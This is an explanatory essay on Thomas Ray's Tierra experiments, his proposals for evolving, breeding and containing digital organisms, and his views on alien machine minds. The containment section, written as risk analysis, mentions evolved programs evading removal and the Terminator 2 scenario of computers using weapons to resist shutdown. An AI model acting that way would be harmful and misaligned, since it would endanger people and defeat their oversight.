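# Thomas S. Ray's "Zen and the Art of Creating Life" and the evolution of digital intelligence

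## What did Thomas Ray mean by creating life in a computer?

Thomas S. Ray is an evolutionary biologist who studied tropical rainforests and then, around 1990, built Tierra, a computer system in which small self-copying programs mutate, compete for space and evolve. He explained his reasoning in an essay subtitled "Zen and the Art of Creating Life". He argued that evolution can run inside a computer as well as in organic matter, and that a designer should let it find forms that suit the computer instead of making it imitate plants, animals or brains. Any intelligence that evolved this way, he thought, would probably be alien to us. The essay belongs to artificial life, a field that studies biology by building lifelike processes out of artificial parts.

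Ray's early work had little to do with computers. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications*, the list on his website, starts with a 1975 paper in *Science* on how a tropical vine finds a tree to climb. It also includes work on butterflies that follow army ants and a 1981 Harvard thesis on another vine. He joined the University of Delaware that year. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), a profile in the university's magazine, noted that he had no formal training in computer science. In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, a chapter of her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes that Ray told her he made the change because the slow pace of natural evolution frustrated him and he wondered whether evolvable programs would speed it up.

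Ray (1994) wrote the essay, whose main title is *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, to pass on a way of thinking more than a set of results. He dated the text 21 October 1993, and it came out in the first (double) issue of the journal *Artificial Life*. His website gives two page ranges for it, 195–226 and 179–209. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its contents list *Artificial Life, Volume 1*, has the essay at 179–210 and the next article starting at 211, so 195–226 is a mistake.

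### A second example of life

Natural selection can be stated without mentioning carbon, cells or DNA. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) says roughly that where individuals differ in some heritable characteristic, and one variety of it helps its carriers reproduce, that variety becomes more common over time.

Ray took that generality seriously because of a problem in biology. All known life probably belongs to a single family tree, so biologists have a sample of one and cannot tell which features any life must have and which are peculiar to Earth. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a 1992 working paper that contains most of the technical detail on Tierra, describes the ideal experiment as observing a set of planetary systems, some nearly identical, for billions of years. Ray's practical substitute was to start evolution again in a different medium,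 meaning the material or system in which life exists. The medium of organic life is carbon chemistry, while that of a digital organism, a self-replicating program that can mutate and evolve, is a computer's memory and processor.

For the programs to count as a second example of life, they could not be models of life on Earth. In *Synthetic Biology*, the essay's opening section, Ray distinguished simulation, in which the data in the computer represent something else, such as a population of mosquitoes, from what he called instantiation, in which the data represent nothing else and the pattern in memory is the organism. In most evolutionary simulations of the time, Ray pointed out, each individual was a record with a fixed set of genes, and the simulator copied the records that met its criteria. A digital organism instead contains its own copying code, and it becomes common or rare depending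 on how well that code works.

Nobody therefore has to define success in advance. Under artificial selection, a breeder or a scoring rule determines which individuals reproduce. Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), a popular history of the field, called the absence of such a rule the key to Ray's approach, in which the system was to determine fitness itself. In his interview with Messenger, Ray complained that with simulations "you only get back what you set up."

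Ray had two answers to whether the result should be called "life". His private definition required self-replication and open-ended evolution (evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms), but he distrusted it as the bias of an evolutionary biologist. In the section *Recognizing Life*, he imagined a machine conscious and intelligent enough to join a debate about the definition of life as an equal. The machine would neither replicate nor evolve, yet he did not feel he could deny that the process inside it was alive.

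Ray preferred a looser test. He proposed listing many properties unique to life, including self-replication, evolution, flocking and consciousness, and asking whether a system shows a genuine instance of any one of them. He thought that whether to call the whole system alive was then a question of words. This makes his central claim much more modest than the essay's subtitle. He needed to show that real evolution was occurring in the computer, but not that anything in it was alive in the full sense. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, a later critique, objects that Tierra's programs fail the stricter definition of life because their evolution was not really open-ended. Later experiments bear on this objection.

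### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, which exists only as software on a real machine. In *The Metaphor*, a section of his Tierra paper, Ray compared its parts to those of an ecosystem. Digital organisms use processor time to organize memory, much as living organisms use energy, mostly from the sun, to organize matter. Processor time corresponds to energy and memory to space, and both resources are scarce.

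Ray set aside a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup, and placed in it a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. He had written the ancestor to debug the system, and it does nothing except reproduce. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a second block of memory of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction gives the copy its own virtual processor and stops the parent from writing to the copy's memory. The first reproduction takes 839 executed instructions, and later ones take 813 because the parent does not measure itself again.

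The system runs each program in turn for a short slice of time. Ray could give every program the same slice, which favors short programs because they finish copying themselves sooner, or make the slice proportional to the program's size, which favors neither short nor long programs. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the soup holds some 375 programs and is 80 percent full. A routine called the reaper then starts to free memory by killing programs at the top of a queue, which new programs enter at the bottom. Programs that generate errors move up the queue, so badly working ones tend to be killed early, and most of the rest reach the top as they age.

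The remaining requirement for evolution is heritable variation, which computers are too accurate to produce on their own. Ray had the system flip a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed, and another about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. He also made the processors slightly unreliable, so an instruction that adds one occasionally adds two or nothing.

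This would not have worked with ordinary machine code, the string of bits that a processor executes directly. Computer scientists called machine code brittle, meaning that almost any random change to a working program breaks it. Ray looked for the cause by comparing machine code with the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words", which cells translate into 20 amino acids. A processor with 32-bit instructions has 2³² possible words, or more than four billion, because most instructions contain numbers, such as the address to which the program should jump next. Ray suspected that a mutation was much less likely to produce a meaningful result with billions of possible words than with 64, although he had no data to prove it.

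Ray's remedy was to take numbers out of the instructions. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each five bits long. Five bits form exactly 32 patterns (2⁵), so every mutation yields another valid instruction. A program that needs a number builds it by flipping and shifting bits in its processor.

The remaining problem was jumps, which normally depend on numeric addresses. Ray modeled his solution on molecules, which bind where their surfaces fit rather than locating each other by coordinates. In Tierra, a jump instruction is followed by a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, its complement, and execution continues from there. If there is no match within a set distance, the system records an error and ignores the jump, so a damaged program keeps running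 instead of crashing the machine.

The language worked at the first attempt, which Ray admitted was a problem scientifically, since "nothing was learned about evolvability, because only one language was tested". Three more languages followed, and all four differed in how readily programs evolved in them, but he still could not tell which features were responsible.

### What evolved

Ray had expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing.

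Some of the change made the programs more efficient. Where short programs had the advantage, much smaller descendants replaced the 80-instruction ancestor. The smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, against the ancestor's 839, a 5.75-fold improvement. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray left them running. Programs shrank fastest when mutation affected about one individual in four per generation. At double that rate, the population often died out.

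Some of the gains came from code more intricate than the ancestor's, rather than from cutting code. At the end of one run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. Programmers call this unrolling the loop, and it saves the overhead of checking and jumping back after every copied instruction. Ray described the execution as "a mixed up but functional style that no human would use".

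Tierra became famous for programs that exploit one another. They can do so because Tierra lets any program read and execute the code in another's memory, though not write there. One flipped bit in the ancestor turns the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine. This offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when an ancestor is nearby, its search for the missing routine finds the ancestor's, which it then runs. Ray called it a parasite. It harms its host only by competing with it for space and time. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, errors pile up and the reaper removes them. The two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

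Programs resistant to the parasite appeared next. When Ray put the parasite in a soup between two programs of a certain 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. He tested fifteen parasites of 51 instructions against the same type, and one persisted. Programs he called hyper-parasites then appeared, one of which differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite's own code. The routine loads the parasite's processor with the location and length of the hyper-parasite, and the processor makes hyper-parasites from then on. The parasites died out. The remaining hyper-parasites were closely related, and some 61-instruction programs among them could reproduce only next to others like themselves. These were followed by 27-instruction "cheaters" that sat between the neighbors and captured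 control as it passed from one to the next. The sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

Ray also used Tierra for ecological experiments. He switched mutation off, stocked the soup with hosts of 20 different sizes and ran it for 30 million instructions. Only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes survived, 15 of them hosts. Ecologists know a similar pattern from nature, where a predator can keep the strongest competitor from crowding out the others. Ray reported only one comparison and wrote that it "seems to be" a case of this effect. Still, this kind of controlled test is not possible in a rainforest, and the result is the paper's best evidence that a second example of evolution could be useful to biologists.

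### Evolution or storytelling?

Hayles argued that programs that replicate are a long way from living organisms, and that researchers cross the gap largely by telling stories, in this case about hyper-parasites, cheaters and a reaper. Terms such as "ancestor" and "mother cell" turn changes of magnetic polarity into "the high drama of a Darwinian struggle for survival and reproduction." A promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute, a research center where Ray worked on Tierra, went further and gave the programs solid bodies like stylized ants, with a death's head for the reaper. Tierra itself displays bar graphs of how many programs of each length exist over time, and people discover the strategies afterwards by reading the code. Hayles accepted that Ray had designed Tierra to show these processes and that the biological names explain that intention, so she did not accuse him of laying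 a false story over a neutral machine. But she objected that the names blur the difference between behavior, which belongs to organisms, and the execution of code.

However, Ray's reason for speaking of instances rather than models does not depend on biological vocabulary. If the parasite were called "program 45", it would still be unable to copy itself alone, and it would still multiply beside an 80-instruction neighbor. More kinds of host would still last 30 million instructions with it present than without it, which a bar graph is enough to show. Natural selection consists of copying, inherited variation and differences in survival, and all three take place in the machine.

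Hayles has the stronger argument against the further step, from real evolution to living creatures. The looser test didn't require Ray to take that step, but he concluded in the Tierra paper that it is "rather easy to create life." The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, writing in the same first volume of *Artificial Life*, also questioned whether virtual environments could support instances of life at all, as a review in Times Higher Education noted.

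Ray conceded part of the point about observers. He wrote that biologists would tend to view synthetic life in the terms they already had for organic life, and as an ecologist he had found ecology: "what we see is what we know." He expected that it would take longer to appreciate what was unique to the new forms. The admission is uncomfortable because he wanted a second example of life to learn what the first could not teach, yet he had borrowed two features of his programming language from molecular biology to create it.

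## How would Ray evolve complex digital life, use it and contain it?

The central principle of Ray's essay is that a designer should learn from organic life how evolution works, then "understand and respect the natural form of the digital computer" and let evolution find the forms that exploit it. Ray thought this took considerable art, because a designer can easily borrow too much from biology and end up with an unnatural simulation of the organic world.

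The "natural form" of a computer depends little on what the machine is made of. In *The Computational Medium*, a section of the essay, Ray described the physics of the digital world as the processor's instruction set, the memory, and the operating system that allocates memory and processor time. A digital organism would be the same on chips, vacuum tubes or mechanical switches. In *Evolution and the Medium* (1996), he added that time inside the machine passes in processor cycles. On a single computer, evolution would proceed the same way whether a cycle lasted a nanosecond or a minute.

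### A search through possible genomes

Ray's argument for the principle starts by treating evolution as a search. In *Evolution in Sequence Space*, he imagined a "genotype space" in which each point is a possible sequence of instructions, of any length. Tierra's ancestor has 80 instructions, each one of 32 possible instructions, so there are 32⁸⁰ programs of that length alone, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Flipping one bit of the ancestor can produce only 400 of them.

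The first organism occupies a single point in the space of possible genomes. As it copies itself with occasional errors, its descendants form a cloud around that point. Most mutants cannot reproduce, so the cloud never spreads far into the regions where they fall. Genomes that copy themselves well become common and produce more mutants, which shifts the cloud toward them. Without selection, Ray pointed out, the cloud would spread until it filled the space evenly, growing in volume but not in structure. Selection gives it an intricate shape, because the viable genomes form thin "tendrils and sheets" in an otherwise almost empty space.

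Ray argued that the medium and the environment fix this shape in advance, much as a short equation fixes the intricate figure called the Mandelbrot set. The principle follows because forms copied from organic life worked in carbon chemistry, and there is no reason to assume they will work well in a computer. Evolution instead tests whatever forms lie near those in the current population, whether or not they resemble organic life.

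He added that no living world fills the whole viable region. The starting program and chance influence which parts it reaches, and some parts are habitable only while other organisms occupy other parts. For example, the genome of Tierra's 45-instruction parasite is viable only near an ancestor. This weakens the comparison with the Mandelbrot set, which does not change as people explore it. If other organisms are part of the environment, the set of viable genomes changes as the population evolves, and complete knowledge of the computer would not be enough to determine it.

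Ray's picture has held up well. He extended it from the chemist Manfred Eigen's account of virus populations, and Manrubia, Seoane and Cuesta (2026) also draw on viruses to explain how populations search the space of possible genomes. They conclude that a population can explore only a tiny fraction of that space, yet finds improvements and new functions by mutation close to the sequences that are already abundant. They give a crucial role to abundant phenotypes, which are traits that many different genomes produce. Blind local search can therefore innovate in a vast space, at least in organic life. Whether it can do so in machine code depends on how many programs in the chosen language do useful things, which Ray could not predict.

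Ray suggested that any medium might contain "ecological attractors", roles that very different kinds of organism could fill, so some of what evolved in a new medium might be familiar. Marsupial mammals in Australia and placental mammals elsewhere evolved separately into strikingly similar ecological roles, and parasites appeared in Tierra without anyone designing them.

### Distance in a computer's memory

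Ray's most detailed example of an inappropriate borrowing is the idea of space. A computer numbers the locations in its main memory (RAM) in sequence, so people picture a line on which location 1 is next to location 2 and far from location 1,000,000. In *Spatial Topology*, Ray proposed measuring the distance between two locations by the time it takes to move information between them. Data moving from one RAM location to another has to pass through the processor, and every location is equally far from the processor.

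Suppose a trip between RAM and the processor takes 50 nanoseconds (an invented figure). Copying from location 1 to location 2 takes two trips, or 100 nanoseconds, and so does copying from location 1 to location 1,000,000. In ordinary three-dimensional space, at most four points can all be equally far from one another (the corners of a regular tetrahedron), whereas in this kind of memory millions of locations are.

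Other kinds of storage introduce other distances. If, for illustration, reaching the cache, a small and fast memory, takes 5 nanoseconds and reaching the disk takes 5 million, then two cache locations are 10 nanoseconds apart and two disk locations are 10 million apart. A cache location is 55 nanoseconds from anywhere in RAM, and a disk location is about 5 million from RAM. Between networked computers, the distance is the transfer time, which changes with the traffic. Distances can vary even within RAM. On the Intel processors common at the time, a program could treat any one block of 64 kilobytes as uniform, but all memory outside the block was about twice as far away.

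Ray conceded that memory behaves like a line over short stretches, and described it as many small one-dimensional pieces with no meaningful spatial relationship to one another. A processor usually executes instructions in order of address until it reaches a jump, and Tierra's searches for a matching pattern run through neighboring addresses. This local order matters more than he allowed, because parasites find their hosts through these searches. The interactions that made Tierra famous therefore depended on which programs were near each other in memory.

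Ray wanted digital organisms to live in the complicated geometry that real computers already had in their caches, disks and networks. In what he called one of the essay's "little tirades", he criticized a group of projects that had extended Tierra by giving the programs a two-dimensional world. The argument for these projects was that space with more dimensions allows richer life. The "wires" of a nervous system could not cross in a flat universe, and life would probably be impossible in a one-dimensional one, so a one-dimensional memory must be a terrible restriction. Ray also wanted a richer space, but he thought the premise was wrong.

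### How much may a designer change?

Ray's own system, Tierra, is open to a similar complaint. If the medium consists of the instruction set, the memory and the operating system, Ray wrote most of Tierra's medium himself, and he modeled its addressing on molecules. So the programs that evolved there may suit Tierra rather than computers in general.

Ray replied that a designer should change the standard architecture cautiously, and only where a feature clearly blocks evolution. Tierra's artificial mutations and less brittle language easily pass this test. So does the reaper, because a program that copies itself forever never dies on its own. In *The Genetic Language*, Ray maintained that he had overcome brittleness without fundamentally changing the structure of machine languages.

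The molecular addressing is harder to defend. Jumps needed some replacement for numeric addresses, but nothing about computers required the pattern at the target to complement the pattern at the jump. Ray could have used identical patterns instead. *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) later compared how these two kinds of matching, among other design choices, affect the rate of evolution. Ray's rule needs experiments of this kind, because without them a designer can't tell whether a change is necessary or just reflects a biologist's habit of thought.

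Ray called the principle "only one approach, which I happen to favor" and wrote that it was too early to know which approach would give the best results.

### Programs with many cells

Tierra's programs were at best the equivalent of single cells. Ray wanted a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to 600 million years ago, and he thought that many-celled organisms could produce it. He also had a practical reason for wanting them, because manufacturers were building computers with hundreds or thousands of processors, but programmers could coordinate only a few processors running different code. Ray doubted that they would ever do so on a large scale. Evolution had already achieved this kind of coordination in living things. A human body contains trillions of cells with the same genome, and liver cells use one part of it while muscle cells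 use another.

The cells of an animal stick together, but this has no obvious equivalent in a space where distance means transfer time. Ray kept two other features of many-celled life: all the cells descend from one cell and share its genome, and they specialize in different jobs. He took from the biologist Leo Buss's work on the evolution of individuality the idea that the transition to many-celled life happens when a mother cell controls which genes its descendants use, over more and more generations.

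In a computer, this control could be very simple. In *Computational Implementation*, Ray proposed that the mother cell should set the daughter's instruction pointer at birth. This pointer is a number that determines which instruction a processor executes next. In an invented example, a genome has 300 instructions. The first hundred copy the program, the next hundred look for free memory and the last hundred defend against parasites. If none of these blocks passes control to another, a daughter that starts at instruction 101 will only look for memory, although it carries the code for the other tasks. The mother could also influence the daughter by placing values in its processor.

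Ray later built a simpler version, described in Ray (1998), in which an organism has one copy of its genome and its cells are several processors that execute different parts of it. The underlying hardware ran the processors in turns, so he thought "multi-threaded" was more accurate than "parallel". Because the cells share a single copy of the genome, they cannot diverge genetically, so the design also avoids the conflict that Buss had explored between the interests of a cell line and those of the whole body.

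### A reserve on the network

A complex program also needs some advantage over a simple one. On a single computer, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly will beat a much more complex one, which takes longer to copy and gains nothing from its complexity. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) planned to change this by linking copies of Tierra on thousands of computers, where volunteers would run it in the background on spare processor time. Slack reported in *Virtual Evolution*, a 1994 magazine profile, that Ray estimated a single machine able to provide enough complexity would cost 300 million dollars.

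On the network, the available processor time would vary by place and hour. People mostly leave their computers idle at night, so Ray imagined programs that migrated around the planet each day to stay on the dark side. Because owners' habits differ, a program that could detect idle machines would do better than one that followed the clock. If every program headed for the same idle machine, none would get much time there, which would favor programs that responded to the movements of others. A many-celled program might keep sensory cells on distant machines to send information back to a central one. After that, Ray expected most new complexity to come from organisms adapting to each other. His model was the Amazonian forest that grows on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species live in a very simple physical setting.

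The reserve would also be much larger than a single soup, and Ray's essay gives a way to estimate the effect of size alone. Ecologists have found that the number of species, S, depends on area, A, according to the rule S = KAᶻ, where K is a constant and z is between 0.1 and 0.3. Small areas support small populations, which are more likely to die out by chance. If the same rule applies to memory, a thousand times more memory would multiply the number of species by about 2 (1000^0.1) to 8 (1000^0.3).

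That is a small gain for a thousandfold increase in size, and the rule doesn't predict how complex the species would be. The case for the reserve therefore depends far more on its varied conditions than on its size.

It also depends on a large assumption about the Cambrian explosion. Ray wrote that if complexity had built up steadily through the history of life, evolving complex software would probably be hopeless. The suddenness of the Cambrian explosion encouraged him, provided that such explosions are a general property of evolving systems. But assuming that they are means generalizing from life on Earth, and Ray had turned to computers because life on Earth is only one example. The reserve is easier to justify as a test of this assumption than as a practical way to make software.

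Ray knew that evolving complex digital life might take a long time. He asked volunteers for a long-term commitment and worried that they would drop out within weeks if they got nothing in return. He saw the same difficulty with a rainforest reserve he was promoting in Costa Rica at the time, and wrote that a forest reserve that becomes pasture in five thousand years will have failed.

### Digital husbandry

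Programs that evolve freely do nothing useful for people, because natural selection favors only their own reproduction. Ray proposed to solve this with digital husbandry, which meant letting multicellular programs evolve without interference until they processed information in sophisticated ways, and only then beginning artificial selection for the abilities people wanted. He admitted that this was his most fanciful proposal.

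Ray thought it made more sense to see what digital life evolves and then look for uses, as people did with silk and penicillin. Farmers turned poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but nobody could have bred corn from algae, he argued, because a person who had seen only algae could not imagine corn, and even a person with a full description of corn would not know the steps that lead to it. He imagined biologists landing on another planet at the start of its Cambrian explosion with a list of useful species to produce. Their interference would probably just slow the diversification down.

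"Digital naturalists" would therefore study the reserve and publish what they found. When one of them saw a promising program, breeders would capture it, improve it and reduce its "unruly wild behavior". They could also insert hand-written code into its genome, as genetic engineers insert genes into goats to make them produce a useful protein in their milk. The wild organisms would be in the public domain, but companies could sell the domesticated ones. Ray suggested a shortcut for small pieces of heavily used code, such as parts of an operating system. A programmer could insert the code into a simple digital organism, give the organism processor time according to how well the code performed, and then extract the improved code.

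Ray thought evolution suited looser tasks such as recognizing patterns, but not accounting or anything else that needs exact computation. For such looser tasks, people could check how well a program performed without understanding its code, just as the owner of a guard dog can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family without inspecting its brain. This is less reassuring than Ray made it sound, because such a check covers only the situations people have tried, and the program's ancestors were selected for their own survival.

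The likely uses also narrowed as the plan became more concrete. The essay's examples of useful work were guiding robots and interpreting human languages. By 1995, Ray thought the reserve was much less likely to produce software for robots or for recognizing voices and images, since its organisms would never encounter such information. He expected them to be good at finding their way around a network.

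### Confining what evolves

Ray considered evolution "an extremely selfish process", in which each species does what it can for its own survival regardless of others. In *Living Together*, he concluded that people should treat freely evolving artificial entities as potentially dangerous to organic life and confine them at least until their capabilities are understood. If digital organisms spread across the world's networks, they might evolve ways around every attempt to remove them.

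He thought this was very unlikely. Messenger reported that Ray used a virtual computer partly to keep his programs from spreading like viruses. Outside it, they are only data, as harmless as a text file. To live on ordinary computers, they would have to evolve in ordinary machine code, which is probably too brittle. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray (1995) observed that computer viruses and worms replicate but "fortunately" do not evolve.

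Ray acknowledged that nobody had tested the point about brittleness, and the essay's bibliography contains a possible counterexample. He credits James Gray there with "evolving real programs on a real rather than a virtual machine" before Tierra existed. Gray's programs competed, reproduced and died on a PDP-11, an ordinary minicomputer. Ray didn't say how much they changed, so this is weak evidence that digital organisms could adapt in the wild, but it does support his decision to qualify his claim with "probably".

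The network reserve needed further precautions. Ray explained in the *Network Tierra FAQ* that the reserve's organisms could not reach a computer's disk, its other memory or any machine not running Tierra. If an organism requested any other network address, the system would substitute the closest address belonging to a participating machine. Ray also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send. The computer company Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

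Ray did not think confinement was enough, because the interests of confined organisms could still conflict with those of people. He therefore also wanted to restrict the external devices that evolving systems could use. His example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers become conscious and use the nuclear weapons they control when people try to switch them off. Breeders would also "neuter" any programs put to work so that they could not replicate, and users would run these programs without mutations, which would remove two of the conditions for evolution.

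Ray's plan for husbandry would weaken these precautions. To make domesticated programs faster, he suggested translating them into code that runs directly on ordinary computers. The virtual machine would then no longer contain them, and safety would depend on the neutering and on whatever the breeders had learned about their behavior.

Ray worried more about artificial life made of hardware or organic molecules than about digital organisms, because it would share physical space with people and might consume the same materials. He urged researchers to move such work into special containment facilities as soon as self-replication came within reach. He expected something like domestication for digital organisms, with people keeping some as workers and others in "digital aquariums" for company and for their beauty.

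Ray had no sympathy for colleagues who hoped that artificial life would replace organic life and spread through the universe. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who presented this as the natural next step in evolution. Supporters argued that similar takeovers had happened twice before, when nucleic acids replaced clays as the genetic material and when human culture replaced genes. Ray answered that the first event, whatever nucleic acids took over from, was closer to the origin of life than to a handover, and that culture has been added on top of genetic evolution without replacing it. This is a good reply to the claim that replacement is inevitable, but it does not show that replacement cannot happen.

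The rest of his answer was about values. He thought culture was destroying nature and causing misery, and he had more trust in evolution, which had made the rainforest. He thought organic life could reach the stars with the help of intelligent machines that did not replicate. He preferred to have immortality through his daughter, and hoped to die in his patch of Costa Rican forest and let the scavengers recycle him.

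Ray wrote that people would find it hard even to agree on the best outcome, and that the actual outcome would probably "emerge from the bottom up through the interactions of the players" instead of from rational deliberation. This expectation is awkward for his recommendation of containment, because confining evolving programs, restricting their devices and neutering the useful ones all require people to deliberate and then keep to what they decided.

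## What would a mind native to the computer be like?

Ray hoped that complex many-celled programs would evolve some kind of control system, a network of communicating cells that worked like a nervous system, but he did not expect it to look like one. Other researchers were already building neural networks, computing systems of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In *Digital "Neural Networks"*, a section of his essay, Ray treated these networks as another form that people had copied from carbon-based life into a medium where it did not belong.

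### One bit at a time

A typical unit in such a network multiplies each incoming signal by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a signal. Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and a threshold of 0.7. If the first two inputs each carry a signal of 1, the total is 0.9 and the unit sends a signal. If the third input also carries a signal of 1, the total drops to 0.6 and the unit sends nothing. The network learns by adjusting its weights.

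Ray described how a nerve cell signals another by releasing a chemical that binds to the other cell's receptors. Since the chemical is either present or absent, he reasoned, each message carries one bit. A brain gets more information from when messages arrive, where on the receiving cell they arrive, and what else arrives at the same moment. Processes in a computer, by contrast, send each other bit patterns of any length. A message of 1,000 plain text characters holds 8,000 bits, and the receiver can read it without interpreting the timing of signals.

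Ray therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that digital evolution would produce weighted connections, thresholds and thousands of connections per unit. He also suspected that a medium of logic and information would suit information processing better than chemistry does. If so, digital evolution might produce systems that do everything a natural neural network does "with a much greater simplicity of structure and process".

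Ray was right about the messages, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion. A long message is useful only to a receiver that can interpret it, so sender and receiver have to evolve a shared format, and a mutation in either one can make the whole message worthless. A weight, however, can change slightly and alter the network's behavior only slightly. Ray designed Tierra's language to be less brittle than ordinary machine code, and by the same reasoning evolution might favor weighted connections on any hardware because they are easy to adjust. The needs of learning may explain these connections as much as the chemistry of nerve cells does.

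### Plants and the Turing test

Ray expected intelligent digital organisms to be so alien that people would have trouble recognizing them. In another section of the essay, *Natural Evolution in an Artificial Medium*, he compared them with plants. Plants share an ancestry with animals, but they sense the world so differently that people generally overlook or deny their sensory abilities. Digital organisms would share neither our ancestry nor our physics. Ray had done research on vines and written a 1979 article for *Smithsonian* magazine about the slow-motion "behavior" of rainforest plants. He called plants' sensory abilities "sentient", which many biologists would dispute, but his comparison only requires that people fail to notice what a vine is doing.

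He ended the passage with the advice to "forget the Turing test". The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which, while the machine tries to mislead the interrogator and the person tries to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

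Turing claimed only that passing his test would be good evidence of intelligence, not that failing it would show a lack of intelligence. The encyclopedia therefore dismisses the complaint that the test would miss any intelligence that cannot chat like a human.

In *Forget the Turing Test*, part of a 1996 paper, Ray acknowledged this defense, granting that people always carefully present the test as a sufficient one. He objected that it encouraged researchers to debate and build imitations of people, when a real machine intelligence would probably be nothing like a person. He added that a proper Turing test should even be able to tell apart humans from different cultures.

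The evidence from the time is mixed on whether the Turing test misdirected research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test, designed programs solely to win the prize for best competitor, with no thought that their methods would lead to a machine that could really pass. Ray had this kind of waste in mind. But leading researchers regularly called the competition an embarrassment, which suggests that it did not determine what they worked on.

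Ray's own essay also relies on conversation as evidence, in his example of a machine that can debate the definition of life as an equal. This is close to Turing's idea, except that Ray's machine does not have to pretend to be human. He objects to that pretense, and he has a good case. According to the encyclopedia, a machine that refused on principle to lie would fail Turing's test as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

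In the 1996 text, Ray also described what an intelligence native to the computer might be like. It would live in the internet, and may be spread around the planet at any moment or move to any point on it within milliseconds. It might enjoy spending a few minutes searching a terabyte of data across the network for foolish predictions. It would sense the flow of data directly, without the separate tool a person uses to process data, and its pleasures and pains would be alien to us. Ray thought it would be stranger than a visitor from another planet, because the visitor would probably be carbon-based like us.

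Ray's sketch of a digital mind follows from his account of the computer as a medium, in which distance is the time it takes to transfer data and location hardly matters. The sketch describes where such a mind would live and what it would perceive much better than how it would think. The only interest Ray gives the mind is catching people's foolish predictions, which sounds very much like an interest a human scientist would have.

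### The case against copying a brain

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match and then exceed human intelligence in the near future, and proposed to achieve this largely by copying the brain. The biologist Thomas Ray challenged him at a conference panel on the book in September 1998. The slide titles in *Beyond the Turing Test* (Ray, 1999) already contain most of the argument he published in 2002 in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a collection of critics' essays with Kurzweil's responses.

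The title of Ray's *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* is his name for the plan to create intelligent machines by copying human brains into computers. The plan reminded him of early cinema, when people filmed plays from in front of the stage because they did not yet understand what film could do. He had seen the same habit in virtual worlds. One had a record store with a door to open, racks of CDs and an escalator, though visitors could have moved anywhere instantly. Ray thought Amazon's website, which has no building to walk through, made better use of the medium.

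Kurzweil had written that it was "ultimately feasible" to scan a person's brain, map its cells and connections, and re-create its whole organization, including memories, on a suitable computer. Ray was not sure whether this meant simulating the brain in software from the molecules up or building physical neurons out of silicon. He concluded from the context that Kurzweil meant silicon neurons, and he directed most of his criticism at that idea.

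His first objections were practical, since nobody could map a brain's full structure and activity or build such fine and varied structure on that scale. But he also thought a perfect metal replica would fail. It would be an intricate moving sculpture whose function was unrelated to a brain's, because a brain works by chemistry. Some chemicals travel in tiny packets to a single connection between cells, while others, such as hormones and nitric oxide gas, spread widely through the blood or brain tissue.

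Kurzweil had suggested that someone copying a brain could leave out the parts of a neuron that only keep it alive. Ray replied that keeping the brain alive and processing information cannot be separated in this way. The blood supply sustains the brain but also delivers hormones that take part in its information processing, and the membrane that holds a neuron together also carries its signals.

These are good reasons to doubt a part-by-part replica, but weaker reasons to doubt a model that reproduces what the parts do. Ray also considered such a model and wrote that it would require a deep understanding of the brain and many computing devices that did not yet exist. Those requirements make the project very hard, but a few paragraphs later he called a copy "impossible".

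Ray's emphasis on metal also conflicts with his earlier account of the medium. In the 1994 essay, he described a digital organism as the same on any hardware, because only the logic mattered. If so, the properties of metal cannot prevent a computer from running a model of a brain. The logic might still be unable to represent the chemistry accurately enough, but Ray offered no argument that it is. He instead objected that simulation forces the computer to imitate our physics, chemistry and biology when it could be doing something of its own.

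### The robots and the flask

To show how experience limits imagination, Ray asked readers to suppose that we are all robots with metal bodies and silicon brains, and that we have never heard of carbon-based life. One robot comes to a discussion of artificial intelligence with a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and some dissolved minerals, and asks whether we could build a computer from these.

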